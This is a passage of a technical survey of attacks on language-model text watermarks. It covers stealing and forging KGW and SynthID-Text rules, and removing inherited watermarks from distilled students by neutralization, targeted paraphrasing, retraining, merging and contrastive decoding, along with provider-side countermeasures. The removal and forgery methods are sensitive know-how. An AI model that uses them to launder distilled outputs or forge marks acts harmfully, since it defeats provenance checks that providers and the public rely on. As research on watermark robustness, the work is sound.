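*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who have few marked texts and do not know which preceding tokens the watermark uses. Its method, adaptive stealing, builds eight tables of scores, one for each subset of the three preceding tokens. For example, one table uses only the last token, and another uses the last and the third from last. As the attacker's model generates text, the method switches to whichever table best matches the likely next tokens and their frequencies in the marked text.

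Adaptive stealing learned from 10,000 texts of about 400 tokens each from a KGW teacher, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate accepted 36% to 48% of the resulting forgeries. Jovanović and colleagues' older counting method reached 6% to 19% on the same texts, which adaptive stealing matched with only 2,000. When the attacker's model shared the teacher's vocabulary, the detector accepted 90% to 98% of the forgeries made by adaptive stealing. Preferences for particular tokens are hard to copy precisely if the two models split words differently.

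Zhang and colleagues also tried Pan and colleagues' before-and-after comparison on 10,000 texts. For KGW, the detector ranked a forgery above an unmarked text only 54% to 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. Hardware limited Zhang's team to a small student, OPT-1.3b, so the test may understate how well the method works. A shortage of data matters less to a distiller than to a forger, because the distiller is already collecting a large training set.

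### Stolen rules in the MarkSec benchmark

In *MarkSec*, Li and colleagues compared five stealing methods on KGW. For each setting, they tried to remove the watermark from 100 passages using what the method had learned. Four of the methods are described above. The fifth, B4 (Huang and colleagues, 2025), trains a substitute model on the teacher's outputs and uses it to guide rewriting. The table gives the percentage of all passages that lost the watermark and still scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality. Each range covers two settings of γ.

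| Method | Needs beyond collected text | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | Original prompts | 60–72 | 78–83 |
| Counting (Jovanović and colleagues) | Nothing | 41–42 | 48–53 |
| De-Mark | Live queries, original prompts, token probabilities | 27–42 | 0 |
| Mixed integer programming | Nothing | 10–23 | 44–55 |
| Colour testing (Wu and Chandrasekaran) | Live queries, original prompts | 20–23 | 37–46 |
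| DIPPER, with no stolen rule | Nothing | 59–63 | 80 |

Only B4 did about as well as ordinary paraphrasing. The counting method removed 75% to 88% of the detected watermarks, but its rewrites averaged only about 3 out of 5 for quality, compared with more than 4 for B4. The percentages in the table are also lower because they include passages the detector had missed from the start. Most methods did better at n = 4 than at n = 2, but any rewriting breaks up long windows more often, so this does not mean the longer rule was easier to learn.

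The same benchmark shows that results depend heavily on the set-up. De-Mark removed nothing at n = 4, but 98% to 100% of its forgeries passed the detector at both window sizes, so the removal step was probably at fault. The detector accepted at most 1% of the counting method's forgeries, even though Li and colleagues gave the method 30,000 texts, as many as Jovanović and colleagues had used. One likely reason is a weaker watermark, which is harder to learn. The detector recognised only 56% to 80% of the genuine marked texts in these runs.

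### What makes a rule hard to learn

When the watermark's rule depends on a long window of preceding tokens, the teacher's outputs contain few examples of most prefixes, though an attacker can still learn the rules for common phrases. Jovanović and colleagues tested a KGW variant that hashes the three preceding tokens together. With three of their four attacker models, 22% to 58% of forgeries against this variant succeeded, compared with 73% to 97% against SelfHash. With the fourth, Mistral-7B, 77% to 90% of forgeries against this variant still succeeded.

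The number of tokens the hash uses matters more than how far back they are. Zhang and colleagues attacked KGW variants that use only the first token of the prefix. When that token was one, two or three places back, the matching table produced forgeries that the detector almost always ranked above unmarked text. When it was four places back, every table did much worse, because the attack covered only the last three tokens. An attacker can fix that by including one more token, but there is no such simple fix for a hash that mixes all the preceding tokens.

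*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a watermark that depends on numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words. Jovanović and colleagues' method revealed nothing useful about this watermark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector accepted 2.5% of 200 forgeries. The test did not cover attacks designed to recover the semantic rule.

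A provider can also rotate several keys. If it switches between two keys at every token and counts a token as green under either, detection suffers badly, because with γ = 0.25 about 44% of the tokens in unmarked text would count as green (1 − 0.75²). Switching keys with each answer avoids this problem but gives limited protection. With four keys and the same 30,000 answers in total, Jovanović and colleagues still forged the watermark on 73% of harmful prompts. They also cite 2024 work by Pang and colleagues, which found that switching among more than a few keys makes the watermark easier to remove. Different keys favour different words, so averaging over many answers reveals what the teacher would have written without a watermark.

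*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports better protection, but only against forgery. With one key, forgeries succeeded 75% and 67% of the time on two sets of harmful prompts. Choosing a key at random for each answer, and using a stricter test than accepting text marked with any key, reduced the success rate to at most 26%.

A distiller has less reason to worry about key rotation. A student trained on answers watermarked with several keys inherits a weakened mixture of their rules. Comparing the student before and after training should recover the same mixture, so the distiller does not have to separate the keys to counteract them. Rotation also makes the provider's test harder. If the provider uses four keys equally, each leaves about a quarter of the usual excess, and the provider needs about four times as much text even after combining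 the four tests.

A rule is hard to learn where the teacher has little choice of words. Suppose that after some prefix, one green word has a 99% chance of coming next and ten others share the remaining 1%. With KGW at δ = 3, each green alternative appears about once in 1,000 occurrences of the prefix, and each red one about once in 20,000. The distiller would need about 10,000 occurrences to see a given green alternative ten times, compared with about 50 when ten words are equally likely. This argument rests on arithmetic. Jovanović and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it directly, because both collected news-like text, which leaves plenty of choice. The student inherits little of the watermark where the teacher has little choice, so the distiller loses little by not knowing the rule there.

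### Stealing SynthID-Text

The scores d and D also apply to SynthID-Text, because its tournament tends to favour the same tokens whenever a prefix recurs with the same key. But the strength of the preference varies more than in KGW. In one round between pairs of candidates, a token with a g-value of 1 has its probability multiplied by 1 plus the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 0. It gains 50% if those tokens hold half of the probability, but only 10% if they hold a tenth. Over 30 rounds, a token with middling g-values can gain in one context and lose in another, so averaging over contexts gives a less consistent pattern.

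Pan and colleagues estimated SynthID-Text's rule well enough to counteract the inherited watermark, but they used its distorting version and windows of at most three tokens. The non-distorting version would leave less evidence of the rule for common prefixes such as "the", but it would also leave less of an inherited watermark to remove.

Zhang and colleagues had much less success forging SynthID-Text than KGW. The detector accepted 4% to 13% of their SynthID-Text forgeries. These had only 6% to 8% of the genuine watermark's excess in mean g-value, while their KGW forgeries reached 30% to 33% of the genuine z-score. KGW was the easier target in this comparison because the version they attacked used a single preceding token, whereas SynthID-Text hashed the whole prefix. They also attacked an open implementation of SynthID-Text with their own keys, so the result does not measure the security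 of Google's service.

Access to a detector could make a watermark easier to steal. Milis and colleagues cite Pang and colleagues, who found that an attacker can steal a non-distorting watermark if the detector returns a score for each sentence and the teacher reveals its most likely next tokens. A detector that returns only a yes or no gives the attacker less information.

D, as Pan and colleagues defined it, could not capture SynthID-Text's rule at Google's recommended default length of 5, because the rule would depend on the previous four tokens and D uses at most two. A distiller could extend D to longer prefixes, but few four-token prefixes are common enough to pass the frequency threshold.

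## Applying the learned rule in reverse

A watermarked teacher adds a bonus to the logits of green tokens. A distiller that has estimated the rule can do the opposite and subtract a penalty from the tokens the rule seems to favour:

adjusted logit = logit − δ′ × D

D is the score from the before-and-after comparison of the student, and δ′ sets the strength of the penalty. Jovanović and colleagues had already used stolen scores like this to remove a watermark from single texts and to forge one by reversing the sign. Pan and colleagues applied the subtraction to distillation, either before the student trains or each time it generates text.

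### Where the distiller subtracts the rule

In targeted paraphrasing, the distiller trains a first student on the marked answers only to estimate D. The distiller then has a paraphraser rewrite all the answers, subtracting δ′ × D from the paraphraser's logits at every token, and trains a second student on the rewritten answers. If the paraphraser and the student split text into different tokens, the distiller has to translate the scores from one vocabulary to the other.

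In watermark neutralization, the distiller keeps the first student and changes how it generates text. For each new token, it does the following.

1. The student computes its logits as usual.
2. The distiller's software looks up D for every token in the vocabulary, given the last two tokens of the text.
3. The software subtracts δ′ × D from each logit.
4. Softmax turns the adjusted logits into probabilities, and the student draws its token.

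The made-up example of the prefix "the" shows what the subtraction does. The words "first" and "last" were green and had a D of 0.6, while "best" and "next" had a D of 0. The table gives the student's probabilities, in per cent, after "We caught the".

| Next word | Before training | After training | Neutralized, δ′ = 0.68 | Neutralized, δ′ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 20 | 6 | 7.5 | 11 |
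| first | 20 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| next | 30 | 34 | 42.5 | 64 |
| last | 30 | 36 | 30 | 15 |

Training had raised the combined share of the green words from 50% to 60%. With δ′ = 0.68, the share returns to 50%. "Next" remains more likely than "best" by the same ratio as after training, so the student keeps what it learned from the teacher about this context. With δ′ = 2.5, the value Pan and colleagues used, the share of the green words falls to 25%, and anyone with the key could see that the student underuses them.

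Real scores are much noisier than those in the example. Since even a small random rise gives a d of at least 0.5, many red tokens receive nearly the same penalty as green ones. Equal penalties cancel out in softmax, so only the average difference between green and red penalties matters. This is probably why a strength that overshoots badly in the example came close to balance in the experiments.

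At n = 2, Pan and colleagues' frequency-based weights, which give common prefixes a larger penalty, removed more of the watermark than equal weights with the same total. One would expect this if the student learned the rules for common prefixes best.

### Targeted paraphrasing removes the mark but costs the most

Pan and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-7b and Llama-3.2-1b, with KGW and SynthID-Text at n = 1, 2 and 3. After targeted paraphrasing, they found no evidence of the watermark in any of the 12 combinations. No p-value fell below 0.18, even in tests on a million tokens. Ordinary paraphrasing with the same tool, DIPPER, had left clear traces of KGW at n = 1 and n = 2 in both student models.

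The loss of quality was severe. Llama-7b's MTBench score fell by 26% to 51% compared with a student trained on the original answers. At best, the student kept about a quarter of the gain from distillation, and with SynthID-Text at n = 1 it scored 2.01, below its 2.64 before distillation. On ARC, it scored below its starting point in all three KGW settings. Llama-3.2-1b's MTBench scores fell by 56% to 61%, to between 1.16 and 1.31 out of 10.

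Most of this loss comes from paraphrasing itself. Ordinary paraphrasing had already lowered Llama-7b's MTBench scores by 15% to 32%, and in five of the six settings the subtraction lowered them by only another 5 to 12 percentage points. In the sixth, SynthID-Text at n = 1, it lowered them by another 30. The extra loss is probably partly because the paraphraser never learned the watermark. When it chooses a word the watermark favours, it's usually because the word fits or appears in the original answer, and the penalty then forces a worse choice.

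### Why neutralization preserves quality

With neutralization, Llama-7b's MTBench scores fell by up to 4.9% in five settings and rose by 0.7% in the sixth, compared with the untouched student. Across all three benchmarks, the scores rose in half of the cases.

Pan and colleagues give two reasons. First, the student trains on the teacher's own answers, so no paraphraser can introduce errors. Second, averaging over contexts keeps most of the teacher's knowledge out of D, so subtracting D removes little of that knowledge, as in the example with "next" and "best".

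The results for the smaller student are less consistent. With SynthID-Text at n = 2, neutralization lowered Llama-3.2-1b's MTBench score by 9%, from 3.11 to 2.83. This erased nearly all of the student's small gain from its starting score of 2.78. But with KGW at n = 1, neutralization raised its score by 11%, from 2.88 to 3.20. Nothing in the method would explain this improvement, so differences of this size on MTBench may be largely due to chance.

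A distiller without a detector may not know whether the teacher's text has a watermark. So Pan and colleagues also trained both students on 200,000 unmarked answers and applied neutralization to the students as if there were a watermark to remove. The table gives the results, with ARC and TruthfulQA scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Llama-7b, trained | Llama-7b, neutralized | Llama-3.2-1b, trained | Llama-3.2-1b, neutralized |
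|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 44.5 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.5 | 45.1 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MTBench (out of 10) | 3.99 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 3.08 |

A distiller could thus apply neutralization as a precaution with little loss in benchmark scores. Llama-7b's TruthfulQA score rose by 5.9% in the control, which had no watermark to remove, so similar gains in the watermarked settings are not evidence that the watermark had lowered the student's score.

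Neutralization also worked on MinHash and SkipHash at n = 3. Afterwards, no p-value was below 0.84, and MTBench scores fell by 0.5% to 4%.

### Choosing the strength without seeing the test

Pan and colleagues used δ′ = 2.5 throughout their main experiments, in which the KGW teacher had δ = 3. They also tested a teacher with δ = 5, which they consider unrealistic for a commercial service. A δ′ of 2.5 was too weak for this teacher, and the neutralized Llama-7b had p-values of 0.003 for 10,000 tokens and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for 30,000. Raising δ′ to 3 increased the p-values to 0.09 and 0.01.

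The worked example gives n = 1 for this teacher, but the removal figures fit n = 2 better. Before neutralization, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁵⁹ for 10,000 tokens. At n = 1, even the weaker setting of δ = 3 had given a smaller p-value, 3 × 10⁻⁸¹, for only 3,000 tokens.

The distiller lacks the key, so it cannot tune δ′ against the provider's test. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating the strength of the inherited watermark with Water-Probe, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. Water-Probe compares a model's responses to pairs of crafted prompts, and more similar responses indicate a stronger watermark. For KGW at n = 1, the similarity was 0.007 for an unmarked student, 0.085 for a student of a teacher with δ = 1, 0.137 for δ = 3 and 0.169 for δ = 5. A distiller could compare its own student's similarity with such values and scale δ′ accordingly.

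Pan and colleagues call this estimate rough. The similarity rises about as much between no watermark and δ = 1 as between δ = 1 and δ = 5, so it is better for detecting a watermark than for measuring its strength. The reference values also come from one student, one scheme and one window size, and a distiller may not know the teacher's scheme or window size.

### How complete the removal is

Pan and colleagues conclude that both methods eliminate the watermark completely, because every p-value stays above 0.01. But several p-values for neutralization are only just above that threshold. With Llama-7b and KGW, the p-value was 0.0121 for 3,000 tokens at n = 1 and 0.0124 for 30,000 tokens at n = 2. These were the longest blocks tested at those values of n, and the p-values might not have stayed above 0.01 in longer ones.

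The paper gives only p-values, but the z-scores can be recovered from its formula p = 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the recovered z-scores for the longest blocks in each setting. Negative values mean fewer favoured tokens than the theory predicts for unmarked text.

| Watermark and tokens tested | Unmarked baseline | Llama-7b, targeted paraphrasing | Llama-7b, neutralization | Llama-3.2-1b, targeted paraphrasing | Llama-3.2-1b, neutralization |
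|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, n = 1, 3,000 tokens | −0.3 | −0.8 | 2.3 | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| KGW, n = 2, 30,000 tokens | 0.4 | −0.7 | 2.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| KGW, n = 3, 1 million tokens | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.8 | −2.9 |
| SynthID-Text, n = 1, 3,000 tokens | −3.1 | −2.9 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| SynthID-Text, n = 2, 30,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| SynthID-Text, n = 3, 1 million tokens | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.2 | −3.1 | −2.9 |

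For Llama-7b and KGW at n = 2, the z-scores after neutralization were 1.3 for 10,000 tokens, 1.8 for 20,000 and 2.2 for 30,000. They grow with the square root of the token count, as they would if a small, constant excess of green tokens remained. The excess is about 0.65 percentage points, or 12% of the student's excess before neutralization. If it stays constant, the provider would need about 95,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, or roughly 600 queries at 150 tokens per answer. The untouched student would require only 1,400 tokens.

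For KGW at n = 1, again with 12% of the excess left, the same calculation gives about 9,400 tokens for detection instead of 130. With SynthID-Text at n = 2, roughly a tenth of the trace seems to remain in both students. In these cases, detection is still possible after neutralization but needs many more tokens.

The calculation treats tokens as independent and the median p-value as that of a typical block. It also assumes that the excess would stay the same in further text from the student. If Pan and colleagues cut the blocks of different lengths from the same text, the square-root pattern is weaker support than it looks, because any average excess in that text, even one due to chance, would produce it. The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on the number of blocks. With ten blocks of 30,000 tokens, chance would move the median z-score by about 0.4, but with a single block, a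 score of 2.2 would be only moderate evidence.

The unmarked baseline also adds uncertainty, because its z-score at n = 2 rose from 0.05 for 10,000 tokens to 0.35 for 30,000. If the key caused this rise, rather than chance, subtracting it leaves the neutralized Llama-7b with a score of 1.9, and the provider would need about 135,000 tokens to detect the watermark.

More text also doesn't always make the test stronger. Chang and colleagues found that the usual token test on a student's text detected the most students at around 500,000 tokens and fewer after that. De-duplication limited the new evidence that extra text could add, while the number of scored tokens kept growing. The 95,000 or 135,000 tokens needed here are well below that peak, but the student models in that study were trained on mathematical reasoning, and the peak may differ for other material.

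### When the correction overshoots

Llama-3.2-1b with KGW at n = 3 shows the opposite error. After neutralization, its z-score was −0.9 for 100,000 tokens, −1.6 for 300,000 and −2.9 for a million. Given the first value, the square-root rule predicts −1.5 and −2.8 for the other two. The student now seems to choose green tokens about 0.14 percentage points less often than chance, whereas before neutralization it chose them about 1 point more often.

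Pan and colleagues' test is one-sided, so it counts only an excess as evidence. A deficit gives a p-value close to 1, here 0.998, which looks like complete removal. But a model with no connection to the teacher has no reason to avoid tokens on a secret list. A provider could use a two-sided test, in which a large deviation in either direction counts:

two-sided p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|z|))

For a z-score of −2.9, this gives about 0.004. If the deficit is real and constant, the provider would need about 1.9 million tokens to reach −4. Chang and colleagues' token test began to weaken at far fewer tokens, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for Llama-7b.

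Targeted paraphrasing may overshoot too. With KGW at n = 1, Llama-3.2-1b had a z-score of −2.9 in blocks of 1,000 tokens, which means about 45% of the tokens were green instead of 50%. The same deficit should give a score of about −5 in blocks of 3,000 tokens, but the published p-value for these is again 0.998.

Other p-values near 1 in the paper also don't change with text length. The unmarked baseline for SkipHash, for example, is 0.998 at 100,000, 300,000 and one million tokens, and no value in the removal tests exceeds 0.999. These p-values are therefore a poor guide to the size of a deficit, and the true deficit for KGW at n = 3 could also be larger than it appears.

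A two-sided test needs an unmarked comparison even more than a one-sided test. For the longest blocks, the unmarked baselines for SynthID-Text at n = 1, MinHash at n = 3 and SkipHash at n = 3 would have two-sided p-values below 0.01, so the provider would accuse a student that had never seen marked text. The provider can guard against this by comparing the student with unconnected models, as in a one-sided test, or by checking whether the real key scores unusually high or low compared with many decoy keys.

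An overall z-score near zero may also result from opposite errors that cancel out. The strength of the inherited bias varies with the prefix, but the distiller uses one δ′ for all prefixes, so the penalty may be too strong after some common prefixes and too weak after others. For prefixes below the frequency threshold, the prefix-dependent part of D is zero. A provider with the key could calculate the excess separately for groups of prefixes and look for deviations in both directions. Pan and colleagues report only overall p-values, so their results do not show how much this would reveal.

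### A weaker result in a second study

Yi and colleagues used neutralization as a baseline for their own method, which retrains the student. Neutralization removed much less of the watermark than retraining did in some of their tests. The table gives median p-values for single outputs of up to 512 tokens, with z-scores calculated from them.

| Student and watermark | p-value, untouched | p-value, neutralized | z-score, untouched | z-score, neutralized |
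|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, KGW, N = 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, KGW, N = 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SynthID-Text, N = 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, KGW, N = 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, KGW, N = 2 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SynthID-Text, N = 2 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

With KGW at N = 1, the Llama student kept 80% of its z-score, and the provider could still detect the watermark in a single reply. At N = 2, the provider could reach a z-score of 4 by pooling about six replies. In the Qwen student, neutralization removed nearly all of the KGW trace but hardly any of the SynthID-Text trace.

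For KGW, N almost certainly counts only the prefix, so N = 1 corresponds to n = 2. If N = 1 meant a one-token window, KGW would work just like Unigram and should leave a similar trace. But KGW's trace in the Llama student was much weaker, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at N = 1, compared with 5 × 10⁻³⁴ for Unigram. It is less clear how the window is counted for SynthID-Text. The paper's tables omit neutralization results for Unigram, the easiest rule to estimate.

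The fair comparison is therefore with Pan and colleagues' results for KGW at n = 2, which conflict with these. The teacher, watermark settings and Llama student were the same, but they found no trace of the watermark in 30,000 tokens from the neutralized Llama-3.2-1b.

The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Yi and colleagues trained for one epoch on 32,000 answers, compared with three epochs on 200,000. At about 100 tokens per answer, a prefix at the frequency threshold would occur about 160 times in their set instead of 1,000, which makes the estimate of D noisier. But the Qwen student lost nearly all of its KGW trace after training on the same small amount of data.

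The penalty may also have been too weak. Yi and colleagues do not report their δ′, and a value that was enough for Pan and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1b may not have been enough for Yi and colleagues' Llama student, which had an unusually strong watermark. The student's z-score of 6.2 in at most 512 tokens implies an excess of at least 14 percentage points, compared with about 8.5 in Llama-3.2-1b, even though Llama-3.2-1b had trained on far more marked text. Repetitive outputs or a lower sampling temperature could have strengthened the student's signal.

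Yi and colleagues also reversed the sign of the correction to amplify the watermark, which gives a rough check of the estimated rule's influence. On two sets of harmful prompts, this raised the Llama student's z-score by only about 1 at N = 1 but by about 3 at N = 2. Subtracting the rule on ordinary prompts had lowered the score by a similar amount at N = 1. The correction at N = 1 therefore had the right direction but was too small, either because δ′ was low or because the estimate was poor.

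Their results on quality agree with Pan and colleagues'. On ARC, the neutralized students scored from 1.1 percentage points below the untouched ones to 2.1 points above them. On TruthfulQA, the largest loss was 2.7 points, which left the Llama student with SynthID-Text at N = 2 slightly below its score before training.

### What a provider with the weights can test

Neutralization leaves the student's weights unchanged, so a provider that has them can run the student without the subtraction and test for the watermark as if the distiller had never tried to remove it.

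Reading mode, which Sander and colleagues used in the *TextSeal* experiments, does not need text written by the student, so the distiller's sampling software does not affect it. For Llama-7b with KGW at n = 2, a provider sampling directly from the weights would still see the full excess of 5.4 points, even if the distiller's service shows only 0.65.

Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between text and weights after a different countermeasure, further training on clean reasoning traces. At n = 4 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the two tests on the students' text detected 1% and 3% of the students, while reading mode on the original marked traces detected 95%. The 95% rate overstates what a provider could normally achieve, because the test used the exact traces the students had trained on. On unfamiliar prompts, the rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points across their experiments. Neutralization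 gives the distiller no such protection on unfamiliar text, because it doesn't change the weights.

Neutralization therefore suits a distiller that offers its student only as a service. If the distiller publishes the weights, sells copies for customers to run themselves or has to hand over the weights in a legal dispute, the original model's provider can run the student without the correction. A service may also expose the watermark if it returns token probabilities from before the subtraction.

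Targeted paraphrasing does not have this weakness, because the second student never trains on the original answers. But Pan and colleagues tested only the text these students generated. Ordinary paraphrasing can leave some of the watermark in the weights even when the text no longer shows it, so targeted paraphrasing may too. It probably leaves less, but only a test on the weights could confirm that.

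## Training the watermark out of the student

Neutralization does not protect a distiller that publishes its student's weights, because anyone can run the model without the correction. Such a distiller has to remove the watermark from the weights themselves.

Compressing the model for release does not remove the watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, taught Llama 2 7B a KGW watermark with n = 2 and then compressed the model in several ways. Even after they stored each weight in 4 bits or set half of the weights to zero, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate found the watermark in at least 98% of 200-token passages. The distiller therefore has to train again, either continuing with the same student or starting a new one on cleaner text.

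### Further training on unmarked text

When a student trains on ordinary text, each occurrence of a prefix moves the student's prediction toward the word that follows. That word is green only at the rate expected by chance, so the student's bias toward green words after that prefix shrinks. Its predictions after prefixes that never occur in the new text change only indirectly.

The first two studies of this method seem to disagree. In 2023, Gu and colleagues took versions of Llama 2 7B that had learned the KGW, Gumbel-max or KTH watermark and trained them further on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This training took 2,500 steps, or about 41 million tokens, a quarter of the number used to teach the models their watermarks. They concluded that it removed the watermarks, but they tested only single passages of 200 tokens.

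In 2024, Sander and colleagues used a more sensitive test and still found a trace of the watermark. They trained a student on data that was 10% watermarked, then trained it again on human-written conversations. In reading mode, the second training raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The z-score fell only from about 7.9 to 5.6, so the provider could compensate by scoring twice as many tokens. If the test scored 225,000 predictions, as in their main experiments, the remaining excess was about half a percentage point. In a 200-token passage, that would give a z-score of only 0.2, too small for Gu and colleagues to have noticed.

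Gloaguen and colleagues compared several kinds of further training on their watermarked Llama 2 7B. LoRA, like Q-LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows the percentage of 200-token passages that the detector still flagged, again at a 5% false-alarm rate. Before further training, the detector flagged 99%.

| Further training | After 500 steps | After 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
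| Web text, all weights | 35 | 22 |
| Web text, LoRA | 76 | 52 |
| Mathematics, all weights | 75 | 55 |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 99 | 99 |

Even at the lowest detection rate, 22%, the provider could still detect the watermark by pooling passages. If the passages' scores follow a normal distribution, that rate means an average z-score of about 0.9, compared with about 4 before the further training. Pooling 21 passages, or about 4,200 tokens, would bring the score back to 4. Suppose the same training also left 22% of the excess in Llama-7b, the student in Pan and colleagues' experiments. For KGW at n = 2, the provider would then need about 29,000 tokens instead of 1,400, which is still only a few hundred queries.

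The choice of text matters as much as the amount. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) further trained a watermarked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on German or mathematics. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% in the subject of the new training, but only to 28–40% in other subjects. The mathematics results in the table above come from tests on news passages, and Gloaguen and colleagues found a much larger drop when they tested on mathematics. A provider that doesn't know what text the distiller used for retraining should therefore test in several subjects to find one the distiller missed.

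A watermark is also harder to train out if the student saw more marked text. Gloaguen and colleagues taught KGW to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using either about 40 million or about 9 billion tokens. After 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 48% of the first model's passages and 81% of the second's. After training on web text instead, it flagged 47% and 63%. Most experiments on inheritance used distillation sets of 14 to 20 million tokens, so the watermarks in those students should be relatively easy to weaken.

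Further training also does not fully erase a model's memory of specific texts. *LexiMark* (2025) describes a different kind of mark, made by replacing words in a document with chosen synonyms, and a test of whether a model has memorised the marked text. The test's chance of ranking a training text above an unseen one fell from 97% to 87% after the model, Pythia-410M, was trained further on company emails, and from 97% to 94% after instruction tuning. The tester needs the marked documents, as a provider does when it uses the original answers in reading mode. Reading mode still detected nearly all of Chang and colleagues' students at n = 4 after further training.

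These experiments don't show how much of what the student learned from its teacher would be lost in further training. Gu and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues, and Scharff and colleagues each trained a model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself, so the model had gained no abilities from a stronger teacher that further training could damage. Sander and colleagues' student learned from a different model, but they report only p-values for the second round of training, not benchmark scores. As with dilution, the distiller would also need unwatermarked text that resembles the teacher's answers, because training on web pages would teach the student to write web pages instead of answers.

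Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones, would not need such text. Gloaguen and colleagues left it out because developers of open models used it much less at the time. A reward for correct answers does not specifically penalize green tokens, so it may leave much of the bias in place. The nearest evidence concerns marks that a provider hides in reward scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these marks largely survive reinforcement learning with a clean reward, but not reinforcement learning aimed at removing them.

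### Merging and second-generation students

A distiller still has the student's original weights, from before it trained on the teacher's answers, and can blend them with the trained weights without further training. When Gloaguen and colleagues moved their watermarked model's weights halfway back to the original, the detection rate fell from 99% to 50%. It fell to 17% when they moved the weights 70% of the way, and at 90% it was 4%, no more than the false-alarm rate.

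For a distiller, though, merging would also undo part of what the student learned from the teacher. The experiment could not measure this loss, because the marked model and the original differed little apart from the watermark. Merging would help the distiller only if the watermark faded faster than the useful abilities, and these results do not show whether it does.

The distiller can also train a second student on text written by the first. In Sander and colleagues' experiment with fully marked data at n = 2, the p-values imply an excess of about 25 percentage points in the teacher's text and 3.5 in the student's. If a second student kept the same share, about a seventh, its excess would be half a point, and the provider would need about 130,000 tokens to detect it, instead of the 2,500 needed for the first student. The watermark would probably weaken less than this, because the first student's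 bias is strongest after common prefixes, and the second student learns those best. The second student would also have a weaker teacher than the first did.

A fixed green list can survive another round of distillation well. In *WoE Wrote It?*, Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained a bias towards one secret green list into a few components of large models, so that the weights carried the watermark, as a student's would. They then distilled these marked models into students with an ordinary design. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their detector flagged an average of 92.5% of 300-token texts from the marked models and 79% to 81% of those from the students. A watermark with a separate green list for each prefix would probably fade more, since students learn such rules less well.

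### Training a new student on contrasted text

Yi and colleagues designed a method called contrastive decoding-guided knowledge distillation, which adds a correction between the two generations.

1. The distiller trains a student on the teacher's answers in the usual way. This is the marked student.
2. It paraphrases the same answers with DIPPER and trains another copy of the original model on them. This weak student inherits less of the watermark.
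3. It runs both students on the same text and combines their predictions for each next token into a new score:

   score = (1 + β) × log P(weak) − β × log P(marked)

4. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one and draws from the rest.
5. The distiller trains a fresh copy of the original model on the resulting text.

The last student needs no correction when it runs, and its weights have never learned directly from the teacher's answers.

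The score moves the weak student's prediction further away from the marked student's. Suppose "quick" and "fast" fit a sentence equally well, and only "quick" is green. The marked student gives "quick" 80% and the weak student gives it 60%. With β = 0.5, the combined probability of "quick" is 48%, close to an even choice. With β = 1 it is 36%, so the green word would appear less often than "fast".

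The right β depends on how much of the watermark the paraphraser left. If the weak student has a fraction f of the marked student's bias, measured in log-odds, the two cancel at

β = f / (1 − f)

β should be about 0.7 when f is 0.4 and 4 when f is 0.8, but the distiller cannot measure f without the key.

The same calculation applies to knowledge. Suppose the marked student gives the correct answer to a question with 90% probability, paraphrasing errors have reduced this to 70% in the weak student, and a single wrong answer has the remaining probability in each. With β = 0.5, the probability of the correct answer falls to 54%, because the contrast exaggerates the loss of knowledge along with the loss of the watermark.

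Dropping unlikely tokens limits the damage when the wrong answer is much less likely than the right one. Yi and colleagues keep a token if its value is at least a fraction λ of the top token's value. Their formula applies λ to log-probabilities, which would exclude every token for any λ below 1, so they presumably meant ordinary probabilities.

### How much the contrast removed

Yi and colleagues trained each student for one epoch on 32,000 answers, as in their paraphrasing tests. They used a higher learning rate for larger N, from 10⁻⁵ at N = 1 to 10⁻⁴ at N = 3, which would have helped the students learn the harder rules. The table gives median p-values for single outputs of at most 512 tokens. "Marked" is the student from step 1, and "new" is the student from step 5. For KGW, N = 1 almost certainly corresponds to n = 2.

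| Watermark | Llama-3.2-1B, web text, marked | Llama-3.2-1B, web text, new | Llama-3.2-1B, questions, marked | Llama-3.2-1B, questions, new | Qwen2.5-1.5B, web text, marked | Qwen2.5-1.5B, web text, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.007 | 5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
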